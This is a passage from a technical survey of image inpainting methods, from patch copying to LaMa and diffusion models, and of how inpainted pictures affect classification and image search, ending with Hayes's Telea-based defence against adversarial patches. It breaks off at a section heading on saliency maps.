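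### Copying from elsewhere in the picture

A hole in a brick wall can take its bricks from the rest of the wall. Criminisi, Pérez and Toyama (2003), in *Region Filling and Object Removal by Exemplar-Based Image Inpainting*, fill the hole with small squares copied from the intact part of the picture, 9 × 9 pixels by default. Their program repeats three steps:

1. Choose the pixel p on the edge of the hole with the highest priority, and centre a square on it. Part of this square is already known.
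2. Search the intact picture for the square that differs least from the known part, by the sum of squared colour differences, and copy its pixels into the missing part.
3. Give the new pixels a confidence value, which affects later priorities.

The priority is a product, P(p) = C(p) · D(p). The confidence term C(p) adds up the confidence of the known pixels in the square and divides by the square's area. Original pixels have confidence 1. The data term is

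D(p) = |∇⊥I(p) · n(p)| / 255

where n is the unit normal to the edge of the hole. D is large where a strong edge in the picture runs straight into the hole, and zero where the edge runs alongside it.

For a pixel just inside a straight side of the hole, four of the nine rows in its square are known, so C = 36/81 = 0.44. If an edge with a gradient of 100 per pixel enters there at a right angle, D = 0.39 and the priority is 0.17. At a corner of a square hole, more of the surroundings are known and C = 56/81 = 0.69, but with a gradient of only 10 the priority is at most 0.03. The program therefore extends the strong edge first. The new pixels get a confidence of 0.44, and if a whole layer has that value, C drops to about 0.20 for the next layer inwards.

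If D alone sets the priority, edges can overshoot and keep growing across the hole. C corrects this, but on its own it fills the hole roughly nearest-first, as fast marching does, an order Criminisi and colleagues call onion peel. They tested onion-peel filling on a photograph with a horizon behind the removed object. Sky and sea grew inwards at the same speed, so the horizon bent to follow the middle of the hole. When they used both factors, the horizon was straight.

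In another test, Criminisi and colleagues removed a bungee jumper who covered 12% of a photograph. Copying took 18 seconds and produced plausible shrubbery, water and roof tiles. An implementation of the older diffusion approach ran for 120,000 iterations and left a blur without texture. Copying fails when the picture contains nothing similar to what is missing. They add that their method is not designed for curved structures and cannot tell which of two hidden objects was in front.

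The search takes most of the time, since a 500 × 500 picture has about 250,000 candidates for every square. *PatchMatch* (Barnes, Shechtman and colleagues, 2009) replaced this search with one that starts by giving every square a random match. If a neighbour has a good match, the program tries the square beside that match, because adjacent squares usually have adjacent matches. It then tries random positions at shrinking distances from the best match so far. The matches are only approximate, but the paper's abstract reports a speed-up of 20 to 100 times, enough for interactive editing.

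### Networks that learn to fill holes

Copying from elsewhere in a picture cannot restore a missing window if the picture has no other window. A network can instead learn from other photographs what usually belongs in the hole. Training needs no labels, because a program can cut a hole in a photograph and use the missing piece as the answer. In *Context Encoders*, Pathak, Krähenbühl and colleagues (2016) trained a network with two halves. The encoder compresses the damaged picture into a short list of features, and the decoder builds the missing region from them. A layer between them connects every position to every other, because ordinary convolutions would not carry information from one corner to the opposite one.

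The training minimises a weighted sum of two losses. Here F is the network, x the original picture and m the mask:

L_rec = ‖m ⊙ (x − F((1 − m) ⊙ x))‖₂

L_adv = max over D of E[log D(x) + log(1 − D(F((1 − m) ⊙ x)))]

L = 0.999 · L_rec + 0.001 · L_adv

The reconstruction loss L_rec is the distance between the fill and the original pixels. Used alone, it produces blurry fills. Suppose that a missing pixel is black (0) in half of all similar pictures and white (255) in the other half. Guessing either black or white every time gives a mean squared error of 32,513, while guessing mid-grey (127.5) gives only 16,256, even though the pixel is never mid-grey.

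The adversarial loss L_adv penalises such compromises. It uses a second network, the discriminator D, which is trained to tell real pictures from filled ones, while F is trained to produce fills that D classifies as real. D can easily detect a grey smear, so F has to produce black or white instead. Pathak and colleagues did not give D the mask, because D could use it to recognise fills by the seam at the edge, and F then learned nothing useful.

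Training with only the reconstruction loss, L_rec, produced fills that lined up with their surroundings but were blurry. The fills were sharp but did not fit together when the network used only the adversarial loss, L_adv. Training on the sum of the two losses reduced both faults. On plain textures, however, Photoshop's Content-Aware Fill, which builds on PatchMatch, did slightly better than the network.

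Later networks kept the adversarial training in most cases and changed the architecture:

- GLCIC uses one discriminator for the whole picture and another for a small part of it, so the fill has to suit the scene and also look right close up. It also uses dilated convolutions, which read pixels spaced some distance apart and so cover a wider area with the same number of weights.
- *Generative Image Inpainting with Contextual Attention* (2018) describes a network that makes a rough fill and then refines it by comparing its features with those of known patches, much as Criminisi and colleagues compared squares. A parallel path lets the network add content that the picture does not contain.
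- EdgeConnect first predicts a line drawing of the missing edges and then colours it in.
- DF-Net predicts a fill together with a map of how strongly to blend it with the input at each pixel, which smooths the transition at the boundary. It does this at several resolutions.

### LaMa and the width of view

A 3 × 3 convolution combines each pixel only with its immediate neighbours, so each layer extends the area that can affect an output by one pixel in every direction. The centre of a hole 100 pixels wide is 50 pixels from the nearest known value, so at full resolution the first 49 layers would have only missing pixels to work with there. Shrinking the picture eightfold reduces that number to about six, but those layers still compute little of use at the centre.

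Suvorov, Logacheva and colleagues (2021), in *Resolution-robust Large Mask Inpainting with Fourier Convolutions*, gave their network, LaMa, a view of the whole picture from its early layers. Each Fourier convolution splits its channels into two branches. One branch applies ordinary convolutions. The other works in four steps:

1. A Fourier transform rewrites each channel as a sum of waves of different frequencies and directions. The strength of each wave depends on every pixel in the channel.
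2. The layer stacks the real and imaginary parts of these numbers as separate channels.
3. A 1 × 1 convolution mixes the channels at each frequency, with the same weights for all frequencies.
4. The inverse transform turns the result back into a spatial map.

The layer then combines the two branches. Changing the strength of one wave changes the whole map. This suits repeating patterns such as bricks, fences and rows of windows, which a few strong waves can describe.

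Suvorov and colleagues compared versions of LaMa that differed in their convolutions. Their main score, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), compares the statistics of features that a neural network extracts from filled and real pictures, and a lower score is better.

| Convolutions | Parameters (millions) | FID, narrow holes | FID, wide holes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 46 | 0.60 | 3.51 |
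| Ordinary, deeper network | 74 | 0.63 | 2.62 |
| Dilated | 46 | 0.66 | 2.30 |
| Fourier | 27 | 0.63 | 2.21 |

The type of convolution hardly matters for narrow holes. Dilated and Fourier convolutions, which both have a broad view, do clearly better on wide holes. Dilated convolutions do almost as well as Fourier ones, so most of the gain at this resolution seems to come from the width of view rather than the Fourier transform itself. Fourier convolutions have a clearer advantage on pictures much larger than those in training.

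Training masks mattered at least as much as Fourier convolutions. When Suvorov and colleagues trained the ordinary version on narrow masks, its FID on wide holes was 5.41. Training on wide masks improved this to 3.51, and adding Fourier convolutions improved it further to 2.21. LaMa usually struggles with strong perspective, where a pattern changes size across the picture and no longer repeats regularly.

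### Removing noise step by step

A diffusion model generates pictures by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at a time. (The name has nothing to do with the diffusion of grey values in the older equations.) In training, a program mixes a photograph x₀ with noise ε:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

The number ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the last step, T. The network learns to estimate the noise in x_t. To generate a picture, the program starts with pure noise at step T and works backwards, using the network's estimate at each step to remove some of the noise.

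Lugmayr, Danelljan and colleagues (2022), in *RePaint*, used such a model to fill holes without retraining it. After each step, the program replaces everything outside the hole with the original picture y, mixed with as much noise as belongs to that stage:

x_known = √ᾱ_{t−1} · y + √(1 − ᾱ_{t−1}) · ε

x_{t−1} = (1 − m) ⊙ x_known + m ⊙ x_generated

When ᾱ is 0.25, a known pixel with value 0.8 becomes 0.4 plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.87. Only broad shapes are visible at that stage, so the model determines the layout of the fill early and the details later, as the surroundings become clearer.

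Running each step once is often not enough, because the known pixels come from the original and do not adapt to what the model has just generated beside them. RePaint therefore adds noise to the merged picture to take it back one step, and repeats the step several times. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models for Image Inpainting of Cell Distributions* (2023), which applies the method to images of brain tissue, uses five repeats. With 250 steps and ten repeats of each, one fill requires about 2,500 runs of the network, whereas LaMa needs one.

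Rout, Parulekar and colleagues (2023), in *A Theoretical Justification for Image Inpainting using Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, proved for a simplified linear model that diffusion inpainting can work on masks of any shape without retraining. They also found that RePaint's merging step introduces a bias that hampers recovery of the true picture, even in a two-state process, and proposed a corrected version that provably recovers it. The proof does not extend to the large networks used on photographs. RePaint is still in use. *Statistical validation of calorimeter inpainting with generative diffusion priors* (2026) describes it as a way to fill in readings from dead regions of a particle detector.

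Many later models receive the mask and the damaged picture as inputs during training, so they learn to fill holes directly. They also work on a compressed version of the picture, which reduces the computation in each step, and accept a written description of what the hole should contain. One example is FLUX.1 Fill, which the German company Black Forest Labs released in late 2024. The company's FLUX.1 Kontext (2025) needs no mask. A user describes the change in words, and the model generates the whole picture again. This is convenient for editing but awkward for repairing an attacked picture, because pixels outside the hole can change. A defender who knows the mask can paste the original pixels back around the fill.

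### New objects in the fill

These methods differ in whether the fill can contain an object that was not in the picture, which matters for a classifier. Local averaging may leave a smudge or a visible seam, but it cannot add a face or a wheel because it has no source for one. Copying can duplicate what is already in the picture. When Criminisi and colleagues removed part of a page of typewritten text, their program filled the gap with plausible letters that made little sense. If a mask leaves part of an adversarial patch uncovered, copying could reproduce that part inside the hole.

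A trained network can fill a hole with features learned from its training images. *Design and Development of a Web-based Tool for Inpainting of Dissected Aortae* (2020) describes a version of EdgeConnect trained on 75 scans of the aorta, the body's main artery. All the scans showed healthy aortas, so the network should fill in healthy-looking tissue even where the artery under the mask is torn.

A generative model's ability to invent content can help or harm a classifier. The model may restore enough of a half-hidden dog for the classifier to recognise it, which averaging nearby pixels could not do, or it may put a dog on an empty lawn. Diffusion models also start from random noise, so they can fill the same hole differently each time. Lugmayr and colleagues present this variety as an advantage, but a classifier may label one fill correctly and another incorrectly.

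## How well classifiers and image search read inpainted pictures

Black and colleagues gave pictures filled by eight methods to neural networks and measured how well the networks still recognised them, in order to help find victims of human trafficking. Pictures of victims that circulate online often show a hotel room, and investigators can search a database of rooms to identify the hotel. *Hotels-50K* (2019) introduced a database for this work containing over a million pictures from 50,000 hotels. *The 2021 Hotel-ID to Combat Human Trafficking Competition Dataset* (2021) describes a phone app called TraffickCam, through which travellers can contribute pictures of their rooms.

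Investigators hide the victim in a picture before using it for an image search, particularly if the victim is a child, often by painting over the person in ordinary photo software. The painted shape becomes part of the query and can change the results. Black and colleagues tested whether replacing it with plausible background would bring the results closer to those for the uncensored picture. There is no attacker in this setting and the user supplies the mask, so the experiments measure only the effect of the fill.

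### Scattered holes in pictures of places

The first experiment used 5,000 random pictures from Places2, which has over two million photographs in 365 scene categories, such as classrooms and swimming pools. For each picture, Black and colleagues made seven masks, hiding 10%, 20% and so on up to 70% of the area. A program placed rectangles at random, each about 2.5% of the picture, until they covered enough. In a 512 × 512 pixel picture, a square of that size is 81 pixels wide, far thicker than the scratches Telea's method was meant for. Allowing for overlap, about 9 rectangles hide 20% of a picture and about 36 hide 60%.

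Two of the eight methods were OpenCV's versions of Telea's algorithm and the Navier–Stokes method. The other six were networks trained on Places2: GLCIC, EdgeConnect, DF-Net, the contextual attention network, GMCNN and PIC-Net. GMCNN runs three branches with different filter sizes in parallel, and PIC-Net can produce several fills for the same hole. Two classifiers, ResNet-18 and the larger DenseNet-161, then labelled the results. DenseNet's top-5 accuracy on the untouched pictures was 84.8%.

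| Share of the picture hidden | Blanked | Telea | DF-Net |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 63.9% | 79.6% | 84.3% |
| 40% | 35.9% | 66.1% | 82.6% |
| 60% | 16.4% | 41.8% | 76.5% |

Blanking was by far the worst choice. With 20% of the picture hidden, Telea's method recovered three quarters of the accuracy that blanking lost, and DF-Net recovered nearly all of it. With 60% hidden, Telea's method recovered only 37% of the loss, while DF-Net still recovered 88%. ResNet-18 performed worse on the same pictures. At 60% hidden, its accuracy was 11.3% on blanked pictures and 32.9% on Telea's fills, compared with 82.1% on the originals.

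The missing region can't explain all the damage from blanking, since DF-Net had no more of the original picture to work with. Flat rectangles also add straight edges and corners that weren't in the scene, and classifiers trained on ordinary photographs aren't trained to ignore them.

The comparison probably favors the six networks somewhat, because they were trained on the same image collection as the classifiers and had seen many examples of these kinds of places. A network trained on street scenes might do less well on kitchens. Telea's method uses no training data, so it doesn't have this advantage.

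### Search results change more than labels

For the search test, Black and colleagues used ResNet-18's feature vectors and a database of 100,000 Places2 pictures. They treated the results for the original picture as correct and compared the results for the altered picture with them. Their score was normalised discounted cumulative gain, or nDCG, which gives more credit for results near the top of the list:

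DCG_k = Σ relᵢ / log₂(i + 1)

nDCG_k = DCG_k / (the highest possible DCG_k)

The sum runs over the first k results, and relᵢ is the relevance of the result at rank i. Suppose relevance is 1 for any picture from the original top ten and 0 for everything else. If five of those ten pictures appear in ranks 1 to 5, nDCG10 is 0.65, compared with 0.35 if the same five appear in ranks 6 to 10.

| Share of the picture hidden | nDCG10, blanked | nDCG10, Telea | nDCG10, DF-Net |
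| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 0.141 | 0.525 | 0.837 |
| 40% | 0.022 | 0.174 | 0.661 |
| 60% | 0.005 | 0.034 | 0.420 |

With 20% of the image hidden, inpainting with Telea's method lowered ResNet-18's top-5 accuracy by only 6 percentage points, but the nDCG10 score for image search fell to 0.525. Inpainting with DF-Net didn't lower accuracy, but its nDCG10 was only 0.837. With 60% hidden, searching with an image inpainted by Telea's method returned almost none of the results that the original image returned.

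One reason is that the database is crowded. With 100,000 pictures in 365 categories, an average category has about 270, and many of them match a query almost equally well. A small shift in the query's vector can therefore replace one set of close matches with another. A low nDCG means the vector moved, but the new results may still be useful. For example, if a search with a beach picture returns ten different beach pictures after inpainting, it scores zero, even though the results would suit someone who only wanted beaches.

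### Why picture quality is a poor guide

Black and colleagues also compared each fill with the original picture, using the standard quality measures. With 60% of the picture hidden, Telea's method had the highest structural similarity (SSIM) of the eight methods but the lowest classification accuracy.

| Method, 60% hidden | SSIM | PSNR (dB) | DenseNet top-5 accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Telea | 0.617 | 17.5 | 41.8% |
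| Navier–Stokes | 0.614 | 17.5 | 42.0% |
| EdgeConnect | 0.611 | 18.7 | 73.2% |
| DF-Net | 0.609 | 18.5 | 76.5% |
| Contextual attention | 0.584 | 17.5 | 68.9% |
| GLCIC | 0.548 | 17.4 | 64.4% |
| GMCNN | 0.532 | 14.7 | 56.3% |
| PIC-Net | 0.481 | 16.9 | 53.4% |

PSNR predicts classification accuracy no better. Telea's method and contextual attention have the same PSNR, but classification accuracy on their fills differs by 27 points. GMCNN has the lowest PSNR in the table, yet DenseNet labelled its fills correctly more often than Telea's.

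Among the six networks alone, Black and colleagues found that SSIM correlated with ResNet-18's accuracy when 40% of the picture was hidden. The r² was 0.737, so a straight line accounts for about 74% of the variation in accuracy. But six points are not many, and r² falls below 0.01 when the two older methods are included. SSIM can help in choosing between two similar networks, but it is almost no help in choosing between a network and local averaging.

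Blurry fills get better scores on both measures. If the hole hides grass, a flat green fill with the right average has half the mean squared error of realistic grass whose blades fall in different places, so the realistic grass scores 3 dB lower in PSNR. The error halves for the same reason it did when we guessed mid-grey for a pixel that could be black or white.

SSIM has the same tendency. If the fill a and the original b have the same average brightness but are uncorrelated, the covariance is zero and only one factor of the formula matters:

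SSIM = c₂ / (σₐ² + σ_b² + c₂)

This is highest when σₐ² = 0, which means that the fill has no texture. However, a scene classifier needs to detect grass, and the position of each blade matters little for that. A smooth green area may lack the features the classifier learned to associate with a lawn.

*The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (2017) proves a general version of this conflict. For the best possible restoration methods, lowering the average error eventually makes the results less like real pictures. The proof covers any measure of error, including SSIM, although the conflict tends to be milder for measures that capture what a picture shows. *On The Classification-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff* (Liu, Zhang and Xiong, 2019) adds the classifier's error rate as a third quantity and proves that no method can minimise all three at once. This holds for a fixed classifier and for the best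 possible classifier of the restored pictures.

These theorems describe the limit of what is possible, and the methods in the 2020 test were probably well short of it. DF-Net, the only one of the six networks trained without an adversarial loss, ranked first or second on nearly every measure, including picture quality. The theorems still allow a better method to improve all three quantities together.

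Zhang, He and Tan (2016) had already looked for scores better suited to recognition. They worked on identity photographs that Chinese businesses overlay with a mesh of lines to prevent misuse. Earlier programs had removed the lines by matching the clean photograph pixel by pixel. Zhang and colleagues argued that this was the wrong goal because face verification compares compact feature vectors, not pixels.

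Zieliński, Struski and colleagues (2018), in *Cascade Context Encoder for Improved Inpainting*, made the same complaint about PSNR, which they said favours blurred fills. Their alternative checks whether an inpainting network's internal features stay the same when the hole moves:

NSD = (1/Dnk) Σ ‖E(P, M) − Z̄_P‖²

Here E(P, M) is the list of D features the encoder produces for picture P with mask M, Z̄_P is the average of those lists over n masks, and the sum covers k pictures. The score is 0 if the mask makes no difference, and about 1 if changing the mask makes the features completely unrelated. Zieliński and colleagues measured 0.79 for a standard context encoder and 0.56 for their own two-stage version. The score doesn't directly measure the finished fill, and it doesn't apply to Telea's method, which has no encoder.

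*Boosted GAN with Semantically Interpretable Information for Image Inpainting* (2019) came closest to the later study by Black and colleagues. It proposed scoring an inpainted picture by its image search results, with the original picture's results as the correct answer, and applied this score to three standard search collections. Black and colleagues called their study, to their knowledge, the first quantitative evaluation of inpainting for classification and search. Their study was certainly broader, but the 2019 paper had already used search results to score inpainting.

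### Hotel rooms with a person removed

In the second experiment, the one that mattered to investigators, Black and colleagues took 17,150 test pictures from Hotels-50K and hid a person-shaped region covering about 20% of each. They searched a database of 1,027,871 pictures with a ResNet-50 network trained on hotel rooms. A query succeeded if the right hotel was among the first 1, 10 or 100 results.

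| Query | First result | First 10 | First 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 16.4% | 30.0% | 49.5% |
| DF-Net | 14.1% | 27.0% | 46.0% |
| EdgeConnect | 13.3% | 25.0% | 43.7% |
| Navier–Stokes | 13.2% | 25.5% | 44.3% |
| Telea | 13.1% | 25.2% | 44.2% |
| Contextual attention | 12.8% | 24.8% | 44.0% |
| GMCNN | 12.7% | 24.6% | 43.0% |
| GLCIC | 11.7% | 23.1% | 41.6% |
| Blanked | 11.0% | 22.5% | 40.7% |
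| PIC-Net | 8.2% | 17.8% | 33.9% |

Identifying a hotel from a photo of a room is hard even when nothing in the photo is hidden. Rooms in the same hotel can look quite different, for example before and after a renovation, and rooms in different hotels of the same chain can look almost identical. Real investigations are likely to be harder still. *Revisiting Hotels-50K and Hotel-ID* (2022) reports that search models do worse as the test gets closer to real conditions, in which many hotels are missing from the training pictures.

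For the first search result, DF-Net recovered 57% of what blanking had lost and Telea's method recovered 39%, so Black and colleagues were too generous in concluding that the best fills performed on par with the unaltered picture. PIC-Net did worse than blanking, so a bad fill can do more harm than a flat colour. Black and colleagues noticed that PIC-Net tended to put the same repeating texture into different pictures, especially in large holes. It also worked on pictures reduced to 256 × 256 pixels, which may have removed details that distinguish one hotel from another.

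The older methods did surprisingly well here, given that all six networks beat both of them in the first experiment with the same share of the picture hidden. This time the older methods beat four of the six networks for the first result, and only DF-Net beat them in all three columns. Some of these differences are tiny. Telea's method trails EdgeConnect by 0.2 percentage points, or about 34 of the 17,150 queries. It trails DF-Net by about 170 queries.

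Telea's method moved up the ranking because most of the networks did worse, and the shape of the hole may be part of the reason. In a 512 × 512 picture, a single hole that covers a fifth of the area and is two and a half times as tall as it is wide measures about 145 pixels across, compared with 81 for each scattered square. The networks had to generate more content from less surrounding detail, and Black and colleagues saw faint repeated textures in the larger fills. Blanking one compact hole may do less damage than blanking many scattered ones, because it leaves most of the room in one piece.

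The task also changed from recognising types of scene to recognising particular hotels. A classifier can recognise a bedroom from almost any bed, including an invented one, but to identify a hotel it needs that hotel's own headboard, carpet or lamp. An invented lamp can lead it to the wrong hotel. A blur adds less false detail, which may explain why fills with little detail did less badly here than on scenes.

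The two experiments can't separate these explanations, because Black and colleagues changed the hole, the task, the network and the score at once. The hotel search was a more forgiving test because it counted correct hotels, whereas the scene search measured agreement with an earlier list. Testing scattered rectangles on the hotel pictures, or person-shaped holes in the scenes, would have shown how much of the change came from the shape. They concluded that the size, shape and distribution of the hole all matter, and that the best method for search may depend on the kind of picture.

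### Faces, and training on covered pictures

A classifier that does badly on blanked pictures could instead be trained on them. A program covers parts of the training pictures so that the network handles holes better and relies less on any single region. The original *Hotels-50K* system did this. Its top search result was correct for 5.9% of the censored queries, compared with 11.0% for Black and colleagues' network on blanked pictures, but the two systems also differed in their networks and in the rest of their training.

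In the journal version of the study, *Evaluation of Inpainting and Augmentation for Censored Image Queries*, Black, Keshavarz and Souvenir (2021) made a fairer comparison by testing inpainting against training on covered pictures, and found that modern inpainting networks did better. Picture quality was again an unreliable guide to recognition, especially for person-shaped holes. The code that sblack15 published in *CensoredImageQueries* covers twelve inpainting methods, four more than before, including PatchMatch. It also adds a third image collection, the celebrity portraits of CelebA, tested with the face recognition network VGGFace. For the comparison with training, it uses ResNet-18 networks trained on covered pictures of scenes and hotel rooms.

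Faces are a hard case because identity depends on small differences. Inpainting can give a portrait an ordinary-looking nose that doesn't match the person's own.

More recent results on training with covered pictures are mixed. In *Evaluating the Impact of Data Anonymization on Image Retrieval*, Chen, Eberhardinger and Maucher (2026) studied a system that helps police in the German state of Baden-Württemberg check identity documents. Data protection law requires the police to anonymise closed cases before storing them, so the researchers measured how much this impairs later searches. They blanked, blurred or pixelated the sensitive regions and did not test inpainting. They used DINOv2, which is much newer than ResNet-18 and learns its features from unlabelled pictures.

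Blanking faces instead of pixelating them also hurt image search much more than classification. Chen and colleagues blanked the faces in CelebA portraits and searched them with the original portraits as queries. Counting the top 5% of the original results as correct, mean average precision was 31.0 out of 100, against 73.2 with pixelated faces. A simple classifier using DINOv2's features still distinguished men from women in 84.2% of the blanked portraits, compared with 87.9% of the pixelated ones, presumably because hair and background provided enough information.

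The choice of search score matters as much here as it did for the beaches. Chen and colleagues also used a version of nDCG that gives each result partial credit based on how similar it was to the query in the original system. The search of blanked portraits scored 77.1 on that version instead of 31.0.

Training DINOv2 only on portraits with blanked faces lowered mean average precision from 31.0 to 10.2 and accuracy at telling men from women from 84.2% to 78.9%. Training on blurred faces raised that accuracy from 86.3% to 89.8%. For scanned documents with all the text blanked, training on similar documents raised classification accuracy from 58.3% to 61.9%.

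Chen and colleagues point out that the search figures are biased against the retrained networks, because the correct answers are the results returned by the network trained on the original pictures. The classification figures don't have this bias, but they are also mixed. Whether a network benefits from training on covered pictures evidently depends on what is missing. Removing the text from a page leaves its layout visible, while blanking out a face removes most of the useful information.

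### Newer generators

The 2020 ranking of eight networks is too old to guide the choice of a method today, since it includes neither LaMa nor any diffusion model. Later experiments have tested newer generators on particular tasks, mostly in medical imaging and biometrics, with mixed results.

Kline, Gaonkar and colleagues (2026), in *From Redaction to Restoration*, compared Telea's method with a diffusion model. Medical scans often have the patient's name printed on them, and hospitals have to remove it before sharing the scans. The researchers added invented names and addresses to 29,876 scans, then filled the text boxes with either OpenCV's version of Telea's method, at a radius of 3 pixels, or Stable Diffusion 2. They did not train the diffusion model on scans, and they copied the original pixels back outside the filled areas.

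| Fill | SSIM in the hole | Typical error (out of 255) | F1 score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Telea | 0.96 | 28 | 0.998 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 0.83 | 25 | 0.999 |
| Stable Diffusion 2, told the type of scan | 0.83 | 25 | 0.998 |

The F1 score combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect. Each fill scored better on one of the two measures of picture quality, and the classifier did equally well on both fills. Kline and colleagues suggest that the diffusion model adds fine detail that looks good but lowers SSIM, as in the grass example.

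The experiment provides little evidence about harder cases. The classifier only had to tell MRI, CT, X-ray and ultrasound apart, which is possible from almost any part of the picture, and Kline and colleagues acknowledge that the task was easy. They also report no score for scans with the text blanked out but not filled in, so the classifier may not have needed the fill.

A much larger failure occurred with a generator that could change the whole picture. In *Evaluating the Clinical Impact of Generative Inpainting on Bone Age Estimation*, Matsuoka, Farina and colleagues (2025) prompted OpenAI's gpt-image-1 to remove labels and markers from 200 X-rays of children's hands while preserving all anatomical details. It made three realistic-looking versions of each X-ray.

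A network that estimates a child's age from bone X-rays had an average error of 6.3 months on the original images and 30.1 months on the edited ones. Nearly all of the added error was toward older ages, because the generator had made the bones look more mature, in some cases by fusing growth plates that should have been open. Correcting for this shift still left an error of 19.6 months. A second network, which classified the children by sex, mistook 12 of about 100 girls for boys on the original X-rays and 85 on the edited ones.

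Matsuoka and colleagues describe these edits as restricted to regions outside the hand, but only the written instructions restricted them. The mask they supplied was entirely white, which allowed the generator to redraw everything, and the changes to the bones show that it did. Their result therefore shows a risk of regenerating whole pictures, but not that filling a small hole beside the hand would have had the same effect. Copying back the original pixels outside the labels, as Kline and colleagues did, would have kept the bones intact.

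The three versions of each X-ray also disagreed with one another. For 29.5% of the children, the second network did not give all three the same label. In *MoDE*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to turn this kind of variation to advantage in recognising people who wear face masks. They warn that a reconstructed face can look convincing and still be ambiguous about whose face it is. Their system therefore uses RePaint's procedure to make several fills and compares each of them, along with the original covered picture, with every face in a database. It adds up the similarities:

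S = Σ w(xᵢ) s(xᵢ)

Here s(xᵢ) is the list of similarities between version xᵢ and the stored faces, and w(xᵢ) is a weight from a small network trained to estimate how much each version reveals about identity. The weights add up to one, and the system picks the stored face with the highest total. If one fill has the wrong jaw, the others can outweigh it. Fan and colleagues report better results than five existing recognition methods on three collections of faces with digitally added face masks. The system is slow because RePaint is slow and each face needs several fills.

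Generators are also used to replace people in pictures with synthetic ones. Chen and colleagues' review of earlier work includes a 2024 comparison of how this affects detectors of faces, body joints and object outlines. A diffusion model harmed the detectors' performance least overall, while an older generator, blurring and blanking all harmed it significantly.

In all these experiments except the X-rays, the pictures contained something that needed removing, and the researchers could say where it was. In *Diffusion for De-Occlusion*, Arun, Bowyer and Flynn (2026) used a program to find what to remove. They wanted to recognise people by their ears, which earrings and earphones often cover. Two detectors look for accessories, a third network traces their outlines, and an inpainting model fills in the outlined areas. They call the model diffusion-based but also describe the procedure as LaMa-style,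 and LaMa is not a diffusion model.

Twelve versions of a recognition network were tested on four collections of ear pictures. They were scored by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that the network rates two pictures of the same ear as more alike than two pictures of different ears.

| Collection | Networks that did better with inpainting |
| --- | --- |
| AWE | 1 of 12 |
| OPIB | 3 of 12 |
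| WPUT | 0 of 12 |
| EarVN1.0 | 11 of 12 |

Inpainting helped in 15 of 48 comparisons. Arun and colleagues conclude that it can be a useful aid. This is true for EarVN1.0, where the pictures are small and taken in uncontrolled conditions, but inpainting usually made results worse on the other three collections.

In the AWE collection, 91% of the pictures show no accessories, so the program should have left them unchanged. Yet the AUC of one small network fell from 0.983 to 0.926, a drop that bad fills in the remaining 9% could hardly cause by themselves. Arun and colleagues mention masking errors and padding artefacts among the failures they found. If the detector marked part of a bare ear as an earring, the program would erase features the network uses.

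## The first patch defence built on Telea's method

In 2018 Hayes proposed treating an adversarial patch as a watermark. Both are foreign patterns placed on an otherwise intact picture, so programs that remove watermarks should also be able to remove patches, or at least make them harmless to the classifier. Other researchers had already linked adversarial examples to watermarks, but they were considering faint noise over the whole picture. Defences that tried to remove such noise tended to fail once attackers knew how they worked. Hayes thought removal was worth trying again against patches, because a patch covers a small region and gives a much stronger signal.

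Removing a patch differs from removing a watermark because many watermarks are translucent, so a program can recover some of the picture beneath them, whereas a patch hides everything under it. Removing a patch therefore requires inpainting, and Hayes chose Telea's method because speed mattered more for this defence than fidelity to the original.

### Repair with the location given

Hayes tested the defence on 400 random ImageNet pictures and three classifiers: VGG-19, ResNet-101 and Inception v3. In the main tests, the attacker had full access to the classifier but did not know about the defence. The patches covered 2%, 5%, 10% or 25% of the picture and came from two existing attacks:

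- LaVAN, by Karmon and colleagues, computes a separate pattern for each picture. Hayes ran it in an untargeted form, which stops as soon as the label changes, and in a targeted form, which continues until a randomly chosen wrong label reaches 90% or 99% confidence.
- Brown and colleagues' method produces a universal patch, a single pattern that works on many pictures. Hayes made some that aimed for the label "toaster" and others for "golf ball".

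In the non-blind experiments, the program received the true mask and filled the hole with Telea's method. Reconstructed accuracy, which counts only the pictures that the attack had fooled, was as follows for untargeted LaVAN:

| Size of patch | VGG-19 | ResNet-101 | Inception v3 | Repair time, VGG-19 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 0.990 | 0.986 | 0.985 | 6 ms |
| 5% | 0.935 | 0.947 | 0.959 | 10 ms |
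| 10% | 0.880 | 0.902 | 0.910 | 15 ms |
| 25% | 0.685 | 0.690 | 0.715 | 30 ms |

With the true mask, the program discards the whole patch, so the pattern makes no difference to the repaired picture. Patches covering 25% of the picture fooled VGG-19 every time in all three LaVAN settings, and accuracy after reconstruction was 0.685 in all three, even though the patterns differed. The fall from 0.990 to 0.685 therefore comes from losing more of the picture. VGG-19 usually takes 224 × 224 pictures, and a square covering a quarter of one is 112 pixels wide, at least seven times the thickness at which Telea's fills become noticeably blurred.

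Black and colleagues found a much smaller loss of accuracy with 20% of the image hidden, but their holes were scattered and they counted a prediction as correct if the right label was among the classifier's top five answers.

Hayes writes that the defence still removes the patch successfully in over 68% of pictures when it covers a quarter of the area. This is true of LaVAN, but most of the universal patches of that size did more harm:

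| Universal patch covering 25% | VGG-19 | ResNet-101 | Inception v3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toaster, 90% confidence | 0.662 | 0.589 | 0.606 |
| Toaster, 99% confidence | 0.701 | 0.454 | 0.664 |
| Golf ball, 90% confidence | 0.600 | 0.442 | 0.589 |
| Golf ball, 99% confidence | 0.709 | 0.578 | 0.445 |

Only two of these twelve results are above 0.68, and three are near 0.45. The patch patterns can't explain the difference, since the repair erases them. It must come from the position or shape of the holes, or from which pictures the attack fooled. Universal patches appear in random places and can cover the main object. *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2020) says that attackers in Hayes's setting could use only the corners of the picture. This probably refers to the LaVAN patches. If so, the LaVAN results are a best case, in which the hole usually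 misses the object.

Some of the scores are also based on few pictures. The toaster patch that covered 2% of the area reached 99% confidence on Inception v3 in only about 40 of the 400 pictures. The repair fixed all of them, which gives a score of 1.000.

### Finding the patch with a saliency map

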